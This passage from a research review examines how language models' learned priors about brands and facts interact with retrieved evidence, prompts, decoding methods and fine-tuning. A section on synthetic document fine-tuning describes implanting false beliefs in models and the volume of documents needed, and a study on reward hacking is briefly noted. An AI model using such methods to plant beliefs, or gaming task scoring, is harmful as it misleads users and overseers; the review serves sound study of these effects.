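### Companies that the model barely knows

Search should matter most for companies that have little presence in the model's memory. Chen and Koudas tested this with 55 questions about software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals, a market with many small vendors. They collected another 14,850 answers from the same engines over the same 90 days. The results for ChatGPT were:

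| | Home internet | Proposal software |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the model named the tracked companies from memory | 61–72% | 2–16% |
| Queries with a brand that the user hadn't mentioned | 28% | 3% |
| Factor by which a cited third-party page naming the company raised its odds of a mention | 4.2 | 39.7 |

ChatGPT rarely had the names of specific software vendors to search for at the start, so it took them from a first round of results. A vendor was then much more likely to appear in the answer if a third-party page named it.

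The difference between the odds ratios of 4.2 and 39.7 partly reflects how rarely ChatGPT named the vendors without a supporting page. If it would mention a vendor in 2% of answers without such a page, multiplying the odds by 39.7 would raise this to 45%. For an internet provider it would already mention in half of its answers, multiplying the odds by 4.2 would raise this to 81%. The gains are 43 and 31 percentage points, which are much closer together than the odds ratios.

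Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason third-party pages matter more for small vendors. Gemini's model named the tracked vendors from memory for 60% to 96% of the questions, yet a cited third-party page multiplied their odds by 17.7, compared with 6.3 for internet providers. The model may have information about these vendors without strongly favouring them, or the market may differ in other ways.

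Search also made ChatGPT's rankings of small software vendors more consistent. Chen and Koudas gave each company a single score and checked how often the scores predicted which of two companies the model ranked higher. For internet providers, the scores were right for 75% of pairs when the model answered from memory and 76% when it searched. For the software vendors, accuracy rose from 64% to about 80% with search. The model had no stable order for these vendors until it had read about them, although the more consistent rankings weren't necessarily better.

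These results fit the idea that evidence changes a model's answer less when the model has a strong prior. They come from only two markets, and the software questions were written for one small vendor, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

### When a company's own website is among the sources

Tannenbaum analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models, collected for 75 of Aiso's monitoring projects between June and September 2026. None of the questions named the company that the project tracked. The table shows how often the answer mentioned it:

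| Evidence in the engine's record | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither its website among the sources nor its name in a query | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Its website only | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| Its name in a query only | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| Both | 91.4% | 100% |

The "name only" row is based on just 59 GPT answers and 33 Gemini answers. GPT's search queries included the tracked company's name for only about 1% of its answers.

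The data are observational, so they don't show that adding a company's website to the sources would raise its mention rate from 2.8% to 49.0%. A question that suits the company's product tends to bring up both its website and its name. Tannenbaum therefore also compared repeated runs of the same question on the same engine, leaving out runs with the company's name in a query. When the company's website was among the sources, the mention rate was 40.2 points higher for GPT and 49.0 points higher for Gemini.

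This comparison removes fixed differences between companies and between questions, but it doesn't show whether the mention or the citation came first. The engine produces the two together, so a model that was already going to mention a company may add a link to that company's website.

Tannenbaum also estimated a "prior" for each company and question from how often earlier runs had mentioned the company. Those earlier answers may themselves have depended on search, so the prior isn't a measure of the model's memory. For companies that GPT had mentioned in less than a tenth of earlier runs, the mention rate was 0.9% without the company's website among the sources and 25.1% with it. For those it had mentioned in at least half, the rates were 32.0% and 82.0%. Having the website among the sources was associated with a much higher mention rate in both groups, but companies with the higher prior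 were still mentioned more often.

A smaller test put sixteen questions to ChatGPT ten times each. For four of them, ChatGPT never cited a source. In those 40 answers, one established competitor appeared 30 times and another 28 times, while the company Tannenbaum was studying never appeared. Memory is a plausible explanation, although the model may have read pages it didn't cite.

Aiso has a commercial interest in showing that companies can measure and improve their visibility. Tannenbaum discloses this, but the raw data are private, so outside researchers can't refit the models. The results broadly agree with those of Chen and Koudas, who collected different data on an academic monitoring platform they run.

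### Brands newer than the training data

A company founded after a model's training data ends would allow a cleaner test, because the model can't have learned about it in training. If such companies appeared in the model's answers as often as older, obscure companies with similar coverage in the retrieved pages, what the model learned about companies in training would matter little once it had searched. No published study seems to have made this comparison, or even compared the same model with search on and off for companies known to be that new. Monaco and colleagues leave such companies to future research.

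*The Discovery Gap* (Sharma, 2026) is the closest test. Sharma selected 112 products from the 2025 leaderboard of Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, and asked the models seven questions about each product's category, such as which new tools to try. GPT-4o mini, without search, named the product in 3.3% of its answers, and Perplexity's Sonar, with search, named it in 8.3%. Sonar named 31 of the products at least once, while GPT-4o mini named six.

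Search probably helped, but the two systems use different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone. GPT-4o mini shouldn't have been able to name a product launched after its training. The six it named may have existed before they appeared on the leaderboard, or their names may have matched other text by chance.

Sharma also reports that GPT-4o mini recognised the products 99.4% of the time when the question named them. However, the test counted any answer that contained the product's name as recognition, so it would have included answers such as "I have never heard of [product]."

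Even with search, Perplexity more often named products with links from many other websites (correlation 0.32) and those with a better Product Hunt ranking. A new product may therefore face a popularity bias on the web even when the model learned nothing about it or its rivals in pre-training.

It also depends on whether the model searches when it needs to. In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues gave GPT-4o an optional search tool and asked what caused the boxer Ricky Hatton's death, which was then recent news. The model wrongly answered that Hatton was alive. The same failure would be harder to notice with a shopping question, because a list of older brands can look complete without the new one.

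## Can an instruction make a model set its prior aside?

A model can have the right pages in its context and still answer from what it learned in training. The easiest remedy is to tell it not to. Researchers have tried prompts that restrict the model to the documents provided, tell it to disregard a name or a source, or describe more fully what the user needs. Some of these prompts work much better than others.

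### "Use only these documents"

An early test comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*. They swapped names in passages, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and kept only questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without a passage. One prompt added "based on the given text" to the question. Another presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Some prompts also began with up to 16 worked examples, whose passages were either true or altered. The table shows the memorization ratio:

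| Prompt | No examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| "In Bob's opinion" plus a written instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Examples with true passages made the model rely more on memory, perhaps because those passages agreed with what it remembered. The Bob prompt works partly by changing the question from what is true to what Bob thinks. If Bob says that the capital of Poland is London, "London" is a correct report of his opinion, and the model can give that answer without rejecting what it remembers. This is more suitable for testing reading than for helping a user who wants to know the capital.

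Newer models still break the rule to answer only from the evidence they are given. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open models that were supposed to answer strictly from the context and otherwise decline. Each question came with a context that contained the answer and a nearly identical one that lacked the key information. Without that information, Gemma 4 31B still answered 23% of the time. Qwen3.6 27B did so 28% of the time when it answered directly and 57% when it reasoned first. Some of these answers were correct, so they probably came from memory, while others were unsupported guesses. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5 9B, lowering the rate from 32% to 17%. A model with a low rate may also decline too often. Olmo 3 7B Instruct answered only 12% of the time without the evidence, but declined 48% of the time when it had the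 evidence.

A more direct instruction helps only partly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers against reference answers that the researchers had changed. Telling the model more directly to follow the reference reduced the influence of its own knowledge but didn't remove it. Asking the model to reason explicitly tended to increase that influence when the reference was far from what the model had learned.

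### When the instruction works too well

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, show the risk on the other side. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a Gemini model wrote one passage supporting the right answer and another supporting a plausible false one. The baseline prompt let the tested model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it judged correct. A second prompt, "Verify", told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or decline. These are the results for events before the models' training data ended:

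| Model | False passage, gave its answer: baseline | With "Verify" | True passage, answered correctly: baseline | With "Verify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

A prompt that sounds like a safeguard made every model worse with both false and true passages. With true passages, GPT-5.1 refused to answer almost all of the questions it no longer got right. A model could fail both ways on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in 2021, o4-mini accepted an invented name from the false passage and declined to answer from the true one.

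The check doesn't seem to be the problem. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang also told the models to prioritize the passage without asking for a check. This raised the share of false answers above the baseline, and adding the check lowered it in all five models. Another prompt warned that passages could mislead and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. On the older events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that "Verify" had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

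An instruction can make a model set its memory aside, but the model then does so even when its memory is right. On questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without a passage, the "Verify" instruction raised its rate of false answers by 37 percentage points.

A developer might still want a rule that favours retrieved text, because a model's knowledge goes out of date. But GPT-5.1 mostly followed retrieved text without such a rule when asked about events after its training data ended. With the baseline prompt, it answered 86.9% of these questions correctly when given a true passage, and gave the false answer to 92.0% when given a false one. The "Verify" prompt changed these figures to 78.0% and 91.2%. The models knew few of these answers beforehand, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model has confidently learned something that has since changed, such as the name of a company's chief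 executive.

### An evidence-only instruction for rankings

In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen and colleagues tested an evidence-only instruction on recommendations. For each query, a web-search version of GPT-4o (a 2024 model) collected snippets, and GPT-4o then ranked the candidates. Some queries concerned popular entities, such as SUVs for a family, and others niche ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto.

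The researchers then changed the input and had the model rank again. They either shuffled the snippets or picked two names at random and exchanged them throughout the text. They also repeated the shuffling with an instruction to use only the snippets and no prior knowledge. For a list of *n* names, they measured the average number of places a name moved:

mean rank change = (1/*n*) · Σ |new rank − old rank|.

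| Change to the input | Popular entities | Niche entities |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets shuffled, normal prompt | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Snippets shuffled, evidence-only prompt | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Two names swapped | 2.60 | 4.63 |

In a separate test, GPT-4o compared the names two at a time, and the researchers ranked them by number of wins. This table shows how well that order matched the model's direct ranking, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones:

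| | Normal prompt | Evidence-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 0.911 | 1.000 |
| Niche entities | 0.556 | 0.689 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-training dominates the rankings of popular entities, for which the snippets serve as "confirmation, not discovery", while the literal content of the snippets drives the rankings of niche entities. The rank changes don't support this contrast well.

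If a model followed the snippets exactly, the two swapped names would trade places and the others would stay put. Two random positions in a list of ten are 11/3, or about 3.67, places apart on average. Each of the two names would move that far, so the mean change over the list would be 2 × 3.67 / 10, or 0.73. A model that ignored the snippets would score 0. The reported values of 2.60 and 4.63 are far above both, so many other names must have moved too. Shuffling the snippets, which changes no facts, produced 2.30 and 4.15, so the measure mostly reflects how unstable the rankings are.

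The paper doesn't state how long the lists were, although some example queries ask for a top ten. Length hardly matters for a model that follows the snippets, since the expected value is 0.80 for five names and 0.69 for thirty. It matters more for judging the size of the observed changes. Putting ten names in random order gives an average change of 3.3, so the 2.30 that Chen and colleagues describe as highly stable is about 70% of the way to a random order. Both niche values are above 3.3, which suggests that those lists were longer or that names dropping out of a list inflated the score. With 14 names, a random order would give about 4.6. The paper also doesn't report a repeat run with unchanged snippets, which would show how much the rankings would have moved anyway.

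The evidence-only instruction clearly made the rankings more consistent, especially for niche entities. But consistency doesn't show that the model set its prior aside, because a model that ranked entirely from memory would be perfectly consistent. A better test would be to repeat the name swap under the instruction and check whether only the two swapped names trade places.

Chen and colleagues could also count the names that no snippet supports. In the SUV rankings, the snippets didn't mention Infiniti in 73% of the cases where the model listed it, or Cadillac in 58%. For Toyota and Honda, the figures were 6% and 3%. All of these should fall to zero if the instruction worked, but they don't report the figures separately for the evidence-only prompt.

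### "Ignore the source"

An instruction to use only the evidence leaves the names in the text, so a model can follow it and still prefer a familiar name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied such preferences in 12 models, most of them small and open, by having them choose between pieces of content that had the same meaning but were attributed to different sources.

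The preferences were partly sensible. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about medicine, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. Simple word counts didn't explain the preferences for news outlets. Fox News appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in web text more often than CNN and the BBC did, yet it ranked low and they ranked high. Two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences, which suggests that post-training influences them.

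Khan and colleagues tested models on real news stories about 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names, so a right-leaning article did better under a left-leaning outlet's name. The researchers also told the models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to judge only the quality of the article. The instruction did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. One possible reason is that the outlet's name affects how the model rates the article's quality, in which case an instruction to focus on quality wouldn't remove the effect.

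Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found something similar with newer models and online shops. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. In some cases, an item from a site the model disfavoured met one more of the user's requirements than an item from a preferred site. When the model chose exactly one of these two items, it typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the better item came from the preferred site instead, the model chose the worse one only 2% of the time.

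In a further test, five models chose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a disfavoured site. The table shows how often they chose the preferred site, first with the original prompt and then after each of three separate changes to it:

| Model | Original prompt | Same price added to both products | "No relation" between site and price | Other site "usually" cheap |
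|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the models that the site had no relation to the price changed almost nothing. That statement covers only price, so a model could still prefer a site for its reputation. But when Chen and Koudas told models that brand names had been assigned at random, the names still affected the rankings.

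Telling the models that the disfavoured site was usually cheap worked better, though four of the five still chose the preferred site at least 73% of the time. It also replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and a developer has to know in advance which site the model disfavours. Supplying the actual price avoids both problems, but its effect varied widely.

Hiding the source is more dependable than asking the model to ignore it. When Song and colleagues removed web addresses and site names from the search results, the advantage of preferred sites shrank by 5.8 points on average, and the disadvantage of disfavoured sites by 5.9. A shopping service could hide brands while the model ranks the products, then restore them before showing the results to the user. The remaining text may still reveal a brand, as the masked pages in Monaco and colleagues' experiment often did. Masking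 also removes useful information, such as which journal specialises in medicine.

### Saying what the user needs

Khan and colleagues had more success when they told models what to look for. GPT-4.1 Nano chose among sellers offering the same product on Amazon. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time with no stated goal and 70% of the time when the prompt made price the criterion. A prompt about delivery speed raised its rate of choosing the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. But most of these sellers were little known, so the model had weaker preferences for particular names to overcome.

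Monaco and colleagues tested stated needs where brand names did matter. Before some of their shopping questions, they added three sentences about the buyer's life stage, experience with the product category and attitude to price. They then measured how many more answers per hundred mentioned a brand with ten times as many Google searches, combining answers with search on and off:

| Description of the buyer | Popularity slope | 95% interval for the change |
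|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | |
| Wants to spend as little as possible | 0.80 | −0.29 to −0.07 |
| Same buyer, willing to pay more or seeking value for money | 0.85 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| Different life stage or experience, wants to spend as little as possible | 0.89 | −0.21 to 0.01 |

The last change isn't statistically significant. The researchers compared each description with no description, separately for every engine and sector. Only 12 of the 36 differences were significant, though the slope fell in 11 of those. In sport, the first description lowered the slope on all three engines, for example from 2.02 to 1.19 on Gemini. In insurance, the second description raised GPT's slope from 0.91 to 1.59 and lowered Gemini's from 3.56 to 2.22.

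Monaco and colleagues suggest that a description of the buyer turns a general request into one with constraints, so the engine has to match brands to a budget and a profile instead of listing the best-known options. The search queries fit this explanation. In travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, 86% to 96% of calls included a price word in a query when the prompt described a buyer who wanted to spend little, compared with 25% to 46% when it didn't describe the buyer. But the slope would also fall if the answers named fewer brands. If every brand lost 18% of its mentions, the slope would drop from 0.98 to 0.80 while popular brands kept the same relative lead.

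Bayes' rule suggests why telling a model what the user needs may work better than asking it to be neutral. To ignore a brand name, the model would have to cancel the name's influence, and it may not be able to estimate how large that influence is. A stated need adds evidence, as a good review does. If the model favours brand A over brand B by 20 to 1, it would switch to B given two independent requirements, each of which B is ten times as likely as A to meet. Its preference for A's name would be as strong as before, so it would still choose A if both products met the requirements equally well.

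The most prominent brands may be the hardest to displace by changing the prompt. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put descriptions of ten buyers, such as a solo founder and a corporate vice president, before questions like "best CRM software". They tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pooling the brands from ten answers for each buyer and question. Category leaders stayed about 80% the same from one buyer to another, while up to 75% of the mid-market brands changed. The researchers work at Unusual, apparently an AI brand visibility company.

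Some of that turnover would have happened without a change of buyer. Two sets of repeated answers for the same buyer shared only 42% to 51% of the brands that appeared in either set, compared with 22% to 35% for different buyers. Pooling ten answers can also hide a leading brand's decline, because a brand that falls from nine mentions in ten answers to five is still in the pool. So the leaders' stability is compatible with the lower popularity slopes that Monaco and colleagues found.

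Stating a need also helps a brand only if the model connects the brand with that need. When the prompt described a suitable buyer, the model added Craftsman to many lists of drills but rarely added L.L.Bean to the lists of jackets.

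## Can retraining or a change in decoding correct a prior?

If an instruction doesn't displace a preference, developers can adjust the model's token scores during decoding, when it picks each token, or train the model further. Either method can make the model follow a document it would otherwise have ignored, but most versions do so even when the document is wrong.

### Counting the document twice

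*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding. In the paper's example, LLaMA, an early Meta model, is told that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, it still answers "Two", which was true until 2022.

Context-aware decoding scores every possible next token twice, once with the document in the context and once without it, and combines the results:

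adjusted score = (1 + *a*) · score with document − *a* · score without document.

The developer chooses *a*, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. With invented scores and *a* = 1, the World Cup example could work like this:

| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the document | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Score with the document | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted score | 2 × 3.0 − 5.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 |

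The document narrows the lead of "Two" from 4 to 0.5, so "Two" is still the answer. After the adjustment, "Three" leads by 3, or odds of about 20 to 1.

This result still includes the prior of −4. The document shifts the log odds by 3.5 towards "Three", and the formula counts that shift twice, so the total is −4 + 2 × 3.5 = 3. In general, the formula multiplies the document's shift by 1 + *a*. That could be a sensible correction for a model that responds too weakly to evidence. The base models that Imran and colleagues tested shifted only 0.3 to 0.48 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, and an *a* between about 1.1 and 2.3 would make up the difference.

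The same arithmetic suggests that the method wouldn't help an unknown brand in an equal-content test. If identical descriptions of the two brands don't change the odds between them, doubling the descriptions' effect won't either, and the model will still favor the famous brand.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on the swapped-name passages that Longpre and colleagues created. With *a* = 1, the largest LLaMA model they tested gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. FLAN-T5, a Google model already fine-tuned on instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original passages, which contained the true answers.

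### When the document is wrong

The formula does not depend on whether the document is true. If we replace "Two" with "Paris" and "Three" with "Lyon" in the table above and keep the same numbers, the formula changes a correct answer about the capital of France to a wrong one.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, gave four open models a misleading passage about Lyon. Under ordinary decoding, all four answered Paris without the passage and Lyon with it. In such a case, context-aware decoding makes the wrong answer more likely. If the passage turns a lead of 5 for Paris into a lead of 1 for Lyon, setting *a* to 1 raises Lyon's lead to 7 and its odds over Paris from about 3:1 to about 1,100:1.

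Jiang and colleagues describe this family of methods with one formula:

log odds = (1 − *t*) · log odds without document + *t* · log odds with document.

Ordinary decoding sets *t* to 1, and context-aware decoding sets it to 1 + *a*. A value below 1 gives the document less weight than ordinary decoding does. In the example, Paris would score highest with any *t* below 5/6, or about 0.83. But a low *t* also makes the model keep wrong memorized answers when the document is right, so no fixed value suits both situations.

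Later methods therefore vary the weight from token to token. AdaCAD uses a larger weight when the document changes the probabilities more, and *CoCoA* (2025) adds further signals, such as how concentrated the probabilities are. Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can also shift the output towards the model's memory. It raises *t* above 1 if the document makes the model more confident in its top choice, and otherwise lowers it below 1.

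They first checked what each model knew, then tested it on 400 questions of each type. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for Llama 3 8B:

| Decoding | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Context-aware, *a* = 1 | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| CoCoA | 31.3% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
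| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

Some of the damage is to the form of the answers. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama under strong adjustment copied a whole sentence beginning with "Sudan", which fails an exact match with "Sudan". Qwen2.5 7B instead shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". The adjustment acts on every token, including the one that ends the answer, so it can disrupt an answer even when the model's memory and the document agree.

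ARR clearly improves Llama's results, but in the other three models it answered only 16% to 23% of questions correctly when the document was wrong. It also lost two to four points when the document was right and memory was wrong. Its confidence test is a weak indicator of truth because a fluent false passage can make a model very confident. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) instead predicts conflicts from the model's attention patterns, but its method is still designed to make the model follow the context.

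All these methods need the model's scores, so a company that receives only finished text from a commercial model can't use them, although the model's developer could. Steering the model's internal activations, as Li and colleagues did, requires even deeper access.

### Training a model to follow its context

Developers can also train a model to follow the documents it is given. A typical training example deliberately contradicts the model's memory. The document states that the capital of Poland is London, and the target answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" is also London. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds examples of this type to its training data so that the model can't succeed by relying on memory.

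The same material can be used at every stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning makes "London" more probable. In preference optimization, "London" can be the chosen answer and "Warsaw" the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the developer can reward answers that match the document. But if the reward depends only on that match, it also reinforces repeating a document's errors.

This training can weaken other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open assistant, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers didn't fully explain the loss, because the score also fell among answers of similar length. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained with supporting documents relied more on those documents,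 while storing and using less knowledge of their own. Such a model may suit a service that always retrieves documents, but not one that often has to answer without them.

Ordinary instruction tuning can have the opposite effect. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked, during fine-tuning, how often models followed a document that contradicted their memory. They report that this rate rose at first but began to fall quite early, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. A developer who watched only those benchmarks would miss the decline.

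Their explanation is that some training examples don't require the document. If a passage correctly gives Warsaw as Poland's capital and the model already knows this, it can get the target answer from either source, and training may strengthen the memory. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that models became worse at using information from the user's text after fine-tuning. Examples that depended on such text were rare in all three fine-tuning datasets the researchers examined. When they added a marker to those examples during training, the models did better on tasks that require reading.

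Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They stated each false fact either in one sentence or in a coherent passage. The table shows how often the models followed it:

| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
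| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The results for single sentences are consistent with models relying less on context after tuning, but they compare only the start and end of tuning, so they can't show whether that reliance rose first. The results for passages limit how far this finding applies, because tuned models still followed a well-written document nearly every time, and most retrieved web pages are more like a passage than a single sentence.

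The fall is not necessarily a defect, because the sentences were false and a model that rejected them gave better answers. Fouilhé and colleagues' mixed results on post-training suggest that the direction of the change depends on the training data.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Training for faithfulness makes a model rely on a supplied document over its memory. Synthetic document fine-tuning can change the memory, by training the model on many invented documents that state a new fact as true.

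Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used further training to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, as in pre-training.

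They then tested whether the model used the false temperature when the question didn't mention it, for example by asking it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained model's answers generally fitted the false temperature. A persuasive system prompt also did well on these tests, but a method that edits specific associations in the weights did poorly.

The model trained on a false claim usually defended it when challenged, while the prompted model often gave it up. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns. More reasoning didn't lead the trained model to drop the claim either. A trained version of Qwen3 32B wrote that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

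How well a fact held depended on how plausible it was beforehand:

- The model readily accepted invented news from after its training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. It often found these stories plausible even before the extra training, so not all of that success comes from the documents.
- False events from before that date also held well, although they contradicted the training text.
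- Claims that contradict basic science were fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The probability the original model gave the false option predicted much of the variation in success (r² of about 0.6 on most measures), which is consistent with Bayes' rule.

The model typically began to learn a fact from 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Direct statements of the fact and agreement among the documents mattered, and variety helped the model apply the fact to indirect questions. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, made no clear difference, so the model didn't learn more from a claim because a prestigious source made it, at least in this setting.

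Two studies found limits to these methods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the facts held up less well under repeated objections than facts taught by separate training on 10,000 documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to stop a model that learns to exploit such flaws from misbehaving more widely, but it didn't.

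### When a new fact spreads too far

Training on new text can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text linked joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

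The researchers measured this spread, which they call priming, by comparing the word's probability before and after training:

priming score = average of (probability after / probability before) over unrelated prompts on the same theme.

If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, that prompt would contribute 100. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

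Surprising words caused the most priming. Priming was common when the original model gave the key word a probability below about one in a thousand in its new context, and there was little above that level. Three exposures were enough to show the pattern, even when they were 20 training steps apart. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt.

Three exposures can suffice here, even though Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents, because priming requires a smaller change than implanting a fact. Priming is any rise in a word's probability, and a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would rarely change an answer. An implanted fact has to replace the model's old answer and hold across many different questions.

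The DeepMind team found two ways to reduce priming. The first is to rewrite the text so that intermediate explanations lead up to the surprising word, which reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in small Gemma and Llama models. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the weights, which reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while the model still learned the text. The team doesn't know why this second method works. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that models brought up an implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions, and they reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages.

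An unfamiliar brand name is also an improbable word, so concentrated training on a new drill company might make a model name that company when asked about saws too. This is a guess, because Sun, Aksitov and colleagues used ordinary words such as "ramen" and "electrician".

### Fine-tuning on what people buy

Companies sometimes fine-tune a language model on customers' purchase histories so that it can predict their next purchase. These histories are evidence of what people want, but popular products are common in them too. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports several studies in which such fine-tuning strengthened popularity bias. *SPRec* (2024) reports that DPO, a preference optimization method, also tends to make these recommenders favour items that users have already seen often.

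One remedy in the survey is to weight training examples differently. If blockbusters make up 40% of the films in users' histories but 60% of the films the model learns to recommend, training can count each blockbuster example for less. Correcting this imbalance in the purchase data isn't the same as removing a preference learned in pre-training. *Augment or Not?* (2025) warns that what a recommender learned about language in pre-training may still influence it even after thorough tuning.

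*Filling the Gaps* (2026) adds item information to the prompt instead of retraining the model. It estimates how much the model has learned about each item from how readily the model picks that item as a customer's next purchase, then adds information only for items with low estimates. A shop with thousands of little-known products can update this information more easily than the model's weights.

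### A new company or a corrected fact

A newly founded company is easier to teach a model about in one respect, because the model has no earlier information for new text to contradict. A corrected fact, such as a change of chief executive, is harder because older pages with the previous name may stay in the training text. The experiments with false past events suggest that enough consistent text can replace an old answer.

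In those experiments, half of the training documents stated the new fact, a far higher concentration than a company can expect. Ten thousand documents of 500 tokens each would make up less than a millionth of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pre-training tokens. The smallest amount of praise that Graf and colleagues tested was about half a million tokens, or 1,000 such documents, in a much smaller corpus. A company would need about 118,000 documents to reach the same share of Olmo 3's text. The experiments don't show whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters more. Either way, fine-tuning removed most of the effect of those half a million tokens.

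Advice to publish more pages so that the next generation of models will recommend a brand goes beyond the evidence. Researchers have shown that repeated, consistent text can teach a model a fact, and that praise in pre-training can shift a base model's preference between two companies. None of these experiments tested whether pages published on the open web changed a later commercial assistant's recommendations. Slocum and colleagues' results also don't support seeking coverage in prestigious outlets to influence training, although such coverage may still help a page appear in search results.

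Until a new model is released, information about a company or a corrected fact has to reach the model through retrieval. For a factual question, a clear page can be enough if the model finds it. To test the longer-term advice, a company could publish extra pages about a random half of its new products. It could then ask the next models about all of the products with search off, and check separately whether the models describe the products accurately and whether they recommend them.

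## When is the prior worth keeping?

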